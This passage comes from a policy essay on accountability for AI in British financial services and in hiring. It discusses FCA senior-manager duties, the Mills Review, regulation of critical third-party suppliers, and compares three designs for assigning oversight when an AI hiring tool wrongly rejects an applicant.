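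In the invented example with 100 million actions a day, the senior manager cannot know about any particular action in advance. It would be fairer to judge her on the decisions she controls, such as how many actions the monitor flags, how many reviewers she employs and how quickly they can stop an agent. The law firm TLT gives similar advice in *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. It warns that saying a person is "in the loop" will not be enough, and that firms must be clear about what information the person receives and when they can intervene.

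Managers still don't know exactly how much is enough. Firms had found it hard to apply the existing rules to AI, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), and in October the FCA responded with examples of good and poor practice. Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports that Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks these examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

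The regime also applies only within financial firms. A bank is responsible for what its AI does even if another company built the model, but that company has no senior manager who answers to the bank's regulator. The Mills Review recommends that the FCA seek stronger powers over critical third parties, which are suppliers that much of the industry depends on. It also recommends that the FCA assess models itself, so that it relies less on what developers say about them. Reed and colleagues expected Britain to designate major AI suppliers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would give them some of the same duties as financial firms.

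### Three designs for AI oversight

Cooper and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens, argue that accountability requires deciding who is accountable, what they answer for, to whom and under which circumstances. Naming an overseer answers only the first question, and three designs deal with the others differently. Amina's job application is a useful test of these designs because her rejection came from the way the model and the hiring tool worked together.

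| Design | What happens to Amina's case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One lead party | The lead party must find the cause, but suppliers need not help | It may lack the knowledge to succeed |
| Divided duties | Each company checks its own part, and each part seems reasonable | Nobody has to examine the combination |
| One lead party with mandatory advice | The lead party investigates, and the others must answer its questions and run tests | It costs more, and the advice may be poor |

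A lead party with mandatory advice looks best for Amina, because under that design someone must investigate and can get the information needed. The EU AI Act contains parts of this design, such as written agreements between tool makers and their suppliers, but it divides the duties and has no general lead party after a sale.

Patients in Seoul did better when the specialists took charge instead of advising. If a law left Amina's hospital in charge and made the tool maker its adviser, the law would copy the arrangement that did worse. It would match a closed unit more closely if it put the tool maker in charge and required the hospital to report what it sees, much as Ruth's surgeon still visits to check her wound.

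The maker of a hiring tool is a better leader than the developer of the underlying model. It designed the product for hiring, can correct it for every customer, and could collect every customer's results if the law required hospitals to share them. It can also ask the model's developer a question once on behalf of 1,000 hospitals.

But the tool maker also has a commercial conflict of interest, so it should not be the only one able to stop the tool. Each hospital should be able to stop using it without the maker's consent. This would lead to more false alarms, but each one would interrupt hiring at only one hospital. A regulator or independent auditor should also see the combined results, because the maker has a reason to play down a bad pattern.

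Reed and colleagues choose the organisation that uses the AI as the lead party. This makes most sense for a bank that builds its own agent on a general model, since the bank sets the agent's limits and sees what it does. It makes less sense for a small hospital that buys a finished product. The lead party should be whoever can change the deployed system and see its results across many cases.

The lead party should then name a senior manager to answer for the system, as British financial firms do. If OpenAI's alert of 27 June had gone to such a manager, the test might still have continued. But the manager would have been expected to know about the May warning and would have had to explain the decision afterwards.
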